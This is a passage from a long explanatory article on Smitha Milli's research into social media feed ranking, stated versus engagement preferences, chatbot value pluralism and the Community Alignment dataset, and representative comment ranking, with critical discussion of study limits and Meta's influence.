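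These results are compatible with the audit, which measured the immediate effect of individual tweets on a different platform. But they make it harder to argue that a more hostile feed soon makes people more hostile in general. They also share one of the audit's limits, because changing some users' feeds doesn't change what everyone else has an incentive to post.

### Adding to engagement instead of replacing it

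Milli and colleagues argue that stated preferences should "complement rather than replace engagement". Engagement data are plentiful and still help show what interests people. Survey answers and clicks on "show less" buttons are rare, which makes them harder to predict. Platforms that sell advertising also have a reason to resist anything that reduces the time people spend there.

Some platforms already use stated preferences in this way. Milli co-wrote *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms. According to the review, the experts agreed that many platforms ask users about individual posts, train software to predict the answers and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that the answers usually correlate with platforms' measures of harmful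 or low-quality content, and that using them can make users more likely to keep coming back. Their agreement is useful because they know the companies' unpublished tests, but outsiders can't check it as they could a published experiment.

### A six-month experiment on three platforms

The field experiment by Stray and colleagues, which Milli co-authored, changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, as Twitter had been called since July 2023. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election. A browser extension intercepted each feed and reordered it, or added and removed posts, before the user saw it. The researchers assigned 9,386 people at random to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives:

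- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
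- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as they felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

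The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They had registered ten main outcomes, so a single result significant at the 5 per cent level could be due to chance. The estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way, which somewhat strengthens the case for a real effect. The estimates for *Add News* (0.044 standard deviations) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042) were individually significant.

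People spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. So a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* groups. *Add News* had the largest effect on polarisation and the largest negative effect on users' experience, perhaps because it showed people posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. Milli's simulated feed, by contrast, pleased its readers but didn't improve how they felt about the other side.

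None of the five rankings used people's stated preferences, so the experiment doesn't directly test a feed that does. It also reached people only on desktop computers, although most social media use is on phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and entered the analysis, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. Those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from those who stayed. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and other prominent users would then adapt their posts, but the experiment couldn't test this.

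### Newer evidence from X

Two experiments on X by other teams help explain why earlier results seemed to conflict. As Stray and colleagues report, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move polarising posts down people's feeds. After ten days, the gap in warmth between the parties had shrunk by 2.1 points. Milli and colleagues add that the change didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users between the ranked and chronological feeds, the same two Milli compared. They found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no change in affective polarisation.

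Switching off the ranking therefore seems to reduce polarisation less than targeting hostile posts does. The chronological feed in Milli's audit was calmer than the ranked one, but it still included any recent hostile tweets from the accounts people followed.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the audit's finding about stated preferences. The researchers asked 715 American X users about their personal values and compared the values expressed in their ranked feeds with those in the feeds from accounts they followed. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that the ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers asked about general values, such as humility, instead of individual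 posts, so their result doesn't depend on the same survey question as Milli's audit. They built a browser extension that ranks posts by users' stated values, and they too warn that such a feed could simply echo people's tastes.

### Reception of the audit

The audit reached policy readers through the Knight First Amendment Institute before the journal published it. The Institute's version called for ranking that balances engagement, stated preferences and "sociopolitical outcomes", and warned that ranking by stated preferences could reinforce echo chambers. The journal's 2025 abstract is more cautious, warning of more content that agrees with readers' existing views. It says that giving stated preferences more weight "could promote better online discourse", subject to further research on the trade-offs.

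The audit's effect on policy is harder to establish. Testimony to a House committee mentioned Milli's work, but Yale FDS doesn't identify the hearing, the witness or the research, so the testimony may have concerned work other than the audit.

In October 2025, Milli gave a talk at Yale titled *Intentionally Curated, Collectively Constrained*. Its abstract lists divisive, angry and low-quality content among the side effects of engagement ranking and proposes "intentional and collective alternatives", including CTRL-Rec, a method that lets people adjust their feeds by describing what they want to see.

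## Surveys, preference data and ranking methods at Meta FAIR

Milli's earlier methods estimate what one user values. At Meta, Milli has worked mostly on how one system can serve users who want different things, which would be a problem even if all those estimates were right. For example, a news site may show every reader the same few comments at the top, and a chatbot's default way of answering suits some people better than others.

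In the October 2025 talk at Yale, Milli paired two changes to social media: CTRL-Rec, which gives each user more control, and a ranking constraint that stops popular views from crowding out those of sizeable groups. The pairing is relevant to a problem found in the Twitter audit, where ranking posts by what each user wanted left people seeing less from the other political side. The published tests cover the two changes separately, CTRL-Rec on films and the ranking constraint on comments.

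### What people want from chatbots

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied how people's preferences about chatbots differ, which developers need to know to build systems that can serve people who disagree. They also released a dataset called Community Alignment. Lily Hong Zhang and Milli share first authorship, and their co-authors include Maximilian Nickel and Manon Revel of FAIR and staff from Meta's governance and AI policy teams.

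The project began with a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the national population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to get better at public speaking, and chose the best of four answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta language model. The researchers selected the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between.

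Most of the requests used one of two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy. On the first scale, a traditional choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, and a person's score was the average of their choices. The second scale was scored the same way.

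The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and let them answer freely. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular or more traditional than the balanced one, and made a similar comparison on the second scale. On the answers that the researchers also labelled, its judgements matched theirs 80 to 91 per cent of the time.

People within each country varied widely, but in English almost all the models' scores fell at the secular and self-expression ends of the scales. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. The five countries looked much alike, so on these everyday requests people disagreed far more within countries than between them.

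The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, because including that answer would have tilted the set towards some values. This may make people look further from the models than they are. Participants also judged answers to other people's questions, and might have chosen differently for their own. The gap between people and models was smaller in some other languages, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

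### Why similar answers hide disagreement

Developers usually learn preferences by having a model write several answers, asking people to pick one, and training the model towards the ones they pick. This fails if the answers are too alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer is secular, developers can't learn about this difference from users' choices.

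The choice models from Milli's early work show why more data doesn't help. Suppose a person scores an answer as *a* × clarity + *b* × faith, and the chance that they pick one answer over another depends on the difference between the two scores. If neither answer mentions faith, *b* is multiplied by zero in both scores and drops out of the difference. A devout person and an atheist who care equally about clarity will then have the same chance of picking each answer, however many comparisons they see. The missing lava in *Inverse Reward Design* causes the same problem.

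Researchers usually get several answers from a model by running it repeatedly with some randomness. Each run is independent, so the model's most common kind of answer keeps coming up. Averaged across the models, only 15 per cent of sets of four contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent contained a survival one. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model for all four answers at once, with the instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. The shares rose to 60 per cent for traditional answers and 53 per cent for survival ones, although the instruction didn't mention either scale.

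The researchers tested the effect on PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values. They had GPT-4o choose between answers according to a given set of values, such as traditional values, and trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed those values little more often than the originals. The trained models beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons when the answers were varied, even though those answers came from a single model.

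The same judge made the choices and scored the results. Because the test was whether training could recover that judge's own preference, the judge's mistakes matter less than they might seem. But the test involved no human choices and only two scales. Zhang and colleagues say their evidence that the new sampling works is weaker than their evidence that the old sampling fails.

### The Community Alignment dataset

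The released dataset uses the new sampling method and contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. The comparisons are in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, with about two-thirds not in English. The PRISM dataset has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, almost all in English.

Annotators talked to a model for two to four turns and chose among four answers at each turn. They explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, which lets researchers see how people disagree about the same answers. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, enough to study whether and how one person's preferences on one subject carry over to another.

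The annotators are less representative than the people in the survey. All had to know some English, many had degrees, and 69 per cent of those in India were men. Zhang and colleagues picked a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software.

Zhang and colleagues treat the ability to represent differing preferences as an intermediate step. They don't recommend that models satisfy "any and all preferences", and they cite earlier work on limiting personalisation. Even when the dataset shows that some users want a certain kind of answer, someone has to decide whether a model should give it.

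*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows why that decision matters. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break down the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features, then estimates which features people favour. The researchers applied it to seven datasets, including one from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots. There, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and voters often favoured toxic content instead. Reversing 1,000 of these votes raised the accuracy of a model trained on the data from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent on a safety test, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

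The method also showed that answers in Community Alignment differ in topic and values, whereas those in PRISM differ more in tone and in whether the model engages at all, which supports the case for the new sampling. Movva and colleagues then used the dataset to adapt predictions to each person's taste for paragraphs or bullet points, but not to their political preferences, as one way to limit personalisation.

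Better data may not be enough to make models good at predicting what groups want. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested how well 17 models could identify a Reddit community's favourite among about four options. The best model was right 40 per cent of the time, and models did worse on small communities than on large ones.

### Asking for a different feed

The individual half of the Yale proposal works through users' written requests. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, a team that includes Milli and Dragan, add one term to the usual ranking formula:

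score = engagement score + *w* × predicted satisfaction with the request

The engagement score is the weighted sum that platforms already use. The new term estimates how well an item fits what the user asked for, and *w* sets how much the request counts. A platform could choose *w* or let each user choose it.

A platform may have billions of items, too many for a large language model to judge each one against every request. Carroll and colleagues therefore had a language model make 220,000 such judgments in advance, using invented requests and real films, and trained two smaller models to reproduce them. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted judgment. The lists for films can be prepared beforehand, so a new request needs only one calculation by a language model.

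This makes the method fast enough for retrieval, the stage at which a platform narrows all its content to a shortlist. There, it could find civil posts beyond the few available to Milli's simulated Twitter feed.

The first test used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Carroll and colleagues took pairs of users and tried to make one user's recommendations resemble the other's. They first applied filters for genre and decade, then had a language model write requests and revise them in up to three rounds. The requests closed 30 per cent of the remaining distance for the most similar pairs, and up to about 45 per cent for less similar ones. The language model had access to the target list, which real users don't have.

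The second test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters plus written requests, in varying order. The ratings below are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Filters only | With requests | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
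| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |

A study this small can show that people understood the feature and liked it at first, but not much more. Some participants were personal contacts of the researchers, most were probably keen on films, and all could see which version had the new feature. The paper reports that requests improved satisfaction "without reducing engagement", but a study of 19 people could have missed a sizeable fall. Engagement here meant marking a film as interesting, which is a poor guide to whether someone would keep using a social media feed.

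Because the study used films, nobody in it could ask for a feed without political opponents, so it also doesn't show whether users would choose to hear other views or shut them out, which is the hardest part of the problem.

### Keeping a place for smaller groups

Individual control also can't settle which comments belong at the top of a list that everyone sees. Platforms often try to improve such lists by promoting comments that are civil or that people across political groups approve of. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* that this can hide legitimate views. Incivility detectors disproportionately flag comments in African-American English, and ranking by approval across groups may favour moderate comments over views that only one side holds.

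Their remedy is justified representation, a rule from voting theory. If a platform has *n* users and *k* slots for comments, the rule covers every group of at least *n*/*k* users who all approve of the same comment. At least one member of each such group must approve of at least one of the chosen comments.

With 100 users and five slots, a group needs 20 members to qualify under the rule. If 80 users approve of the same five comments and the other 20 approve only of a sixth, a ranking by total approvals picks the five popular comments, for a total of 400 approvals, and none that the group of 20 approves of. To satisfy the rule, the platform must give one slot to the sixth comment, which lowers the total to 340. Revel and colleagues call the ratio between the two totals, here about 1.18, the price of justified representation.

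They prove that when a platform picks ten comments by diverse approval, the total score can, in the worst case, fall to a tenth of what it would be without the rule. The loss is much smaller when users fall into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members approve. With *g* such groups and *k* slots, where *k* is greater than *g*, the score without the rule is at most *k*/(*k* − *g*) times the score with it, whatever the platform is trying to maximise. For two groups and five slots, this limit is 1.67, and the example is well within it.

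The rule identifies groups by the comments people approve, so the platform doesn't need data on anyone's race or politics. The groups can change with the subject, for example between a city budget and a basketball game.

Revel and colleagues tested the rule on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a service where participants answer questions and vote on each other's answers. The comments came from two sessions of about 300 people, with ten questions in all. For each question, the researchers chose eight comments using three different scores. They chose again with a quick algorithm that adds comments until the rule is satisfied and then fills the remaining slots by score.

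| Score | Users with no comment they approve, without the rule | With the rule | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (total approvals) | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Software rating of qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Applying the rule reduced engagement by only about 5 per cent. The figure of 1.18 for the software rating reflects a loss caused entirely by the shortcut used in place of an exact algorithm. The comments chosen by that rating already satisfied the rule on every question, so an exact algorithm would have left them unchanged and given a figure of 1.

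The guarantee is modest. If one of the 20 users in the example also liked one of the popular comments, the whole group would count as represented, and the other 19 would be too few to claim a slot. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds that when a platform selects seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy the rule, leaving the other five unrestricted. In the Remesh data, one or two comments were always enough. The rule also ignores order, so a group's only comment could come last. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a stricter approach that gives groups close to their proportional share wherever a reader stops in the list.

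The Remesh participants voted on only a few comments each, and software estimated their opinions of the rest. On a social media platform, approvals would often have to be inferred from likes and upvotes, which again raises the question of how well clicks reflect what people want. If the platform misinterprets the clicks, it may protect nonexistent groups and overlook real ones.

Milli has also applied justified representation to organised public debate. In citizens' assemblies, participants often propose questions for a panel of experts, but the panel has time to answer only a few. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule to measure how well the chosen questions represent everyone's interests. Milli wrote the paper with colleagues at FAIR, Stanford, Harvard and the University of Washington.

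### Does Meta use any of this?

None of these papers reports that Meta has used its method in a product. Revel and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and list questions to settle before any platform adopts it, including whether to count all users or only those who saw the post. Meta had only an advisory role in *CTRL-Rec* and *What's In My Human Feedback?*, and university researchers ran the experiments. Meta produced Community Alignment, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that the company trained a commercial model on it. Revel and colleagues say Facebook has ranked comments by diverse approval, but their rule is meant to correct that kind of ranking. Companies seldom publish the details of their ranking systems, so Meta could be using some of these ideas without announcing it.

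Meta's interest in engagement could still have influenced the research. Revel and colleagues write that platforms have an incentive to maximise engagement, and both ranking papers present compatibility with that goal as an advantage. A researcher at Meta may find it easier to pursue methods that cost the company little than to ask whether people would be better off spending less time on its platforms.

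There is also evidence of Milli's independence from Meta. In the Twitter audit, she had already called for balancing engagement with stated preferences, so she didn't adopt that position to suit Meta. *CTRL-Rec* still cites the audit's findings against engagement ranking. Meta's Llama models were among the 21 that Zhang and colleagues criticised for their narrow range of values. Keeping the loss of engagement small also helps anyone who wants a platform to adopt a reform voluntarily.

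Meta's interests probably influence which questions Milli's team asks more than the answers it reports. Outsiders can download the Remesh votes and Community Alignment and check the analyses, but they can't check how representative ranking would affect engagement on Facebook or Instagram. Revel and colleagues say only a live randomised test can settle such questions, and on those platforms it would need Meta's cooperation.
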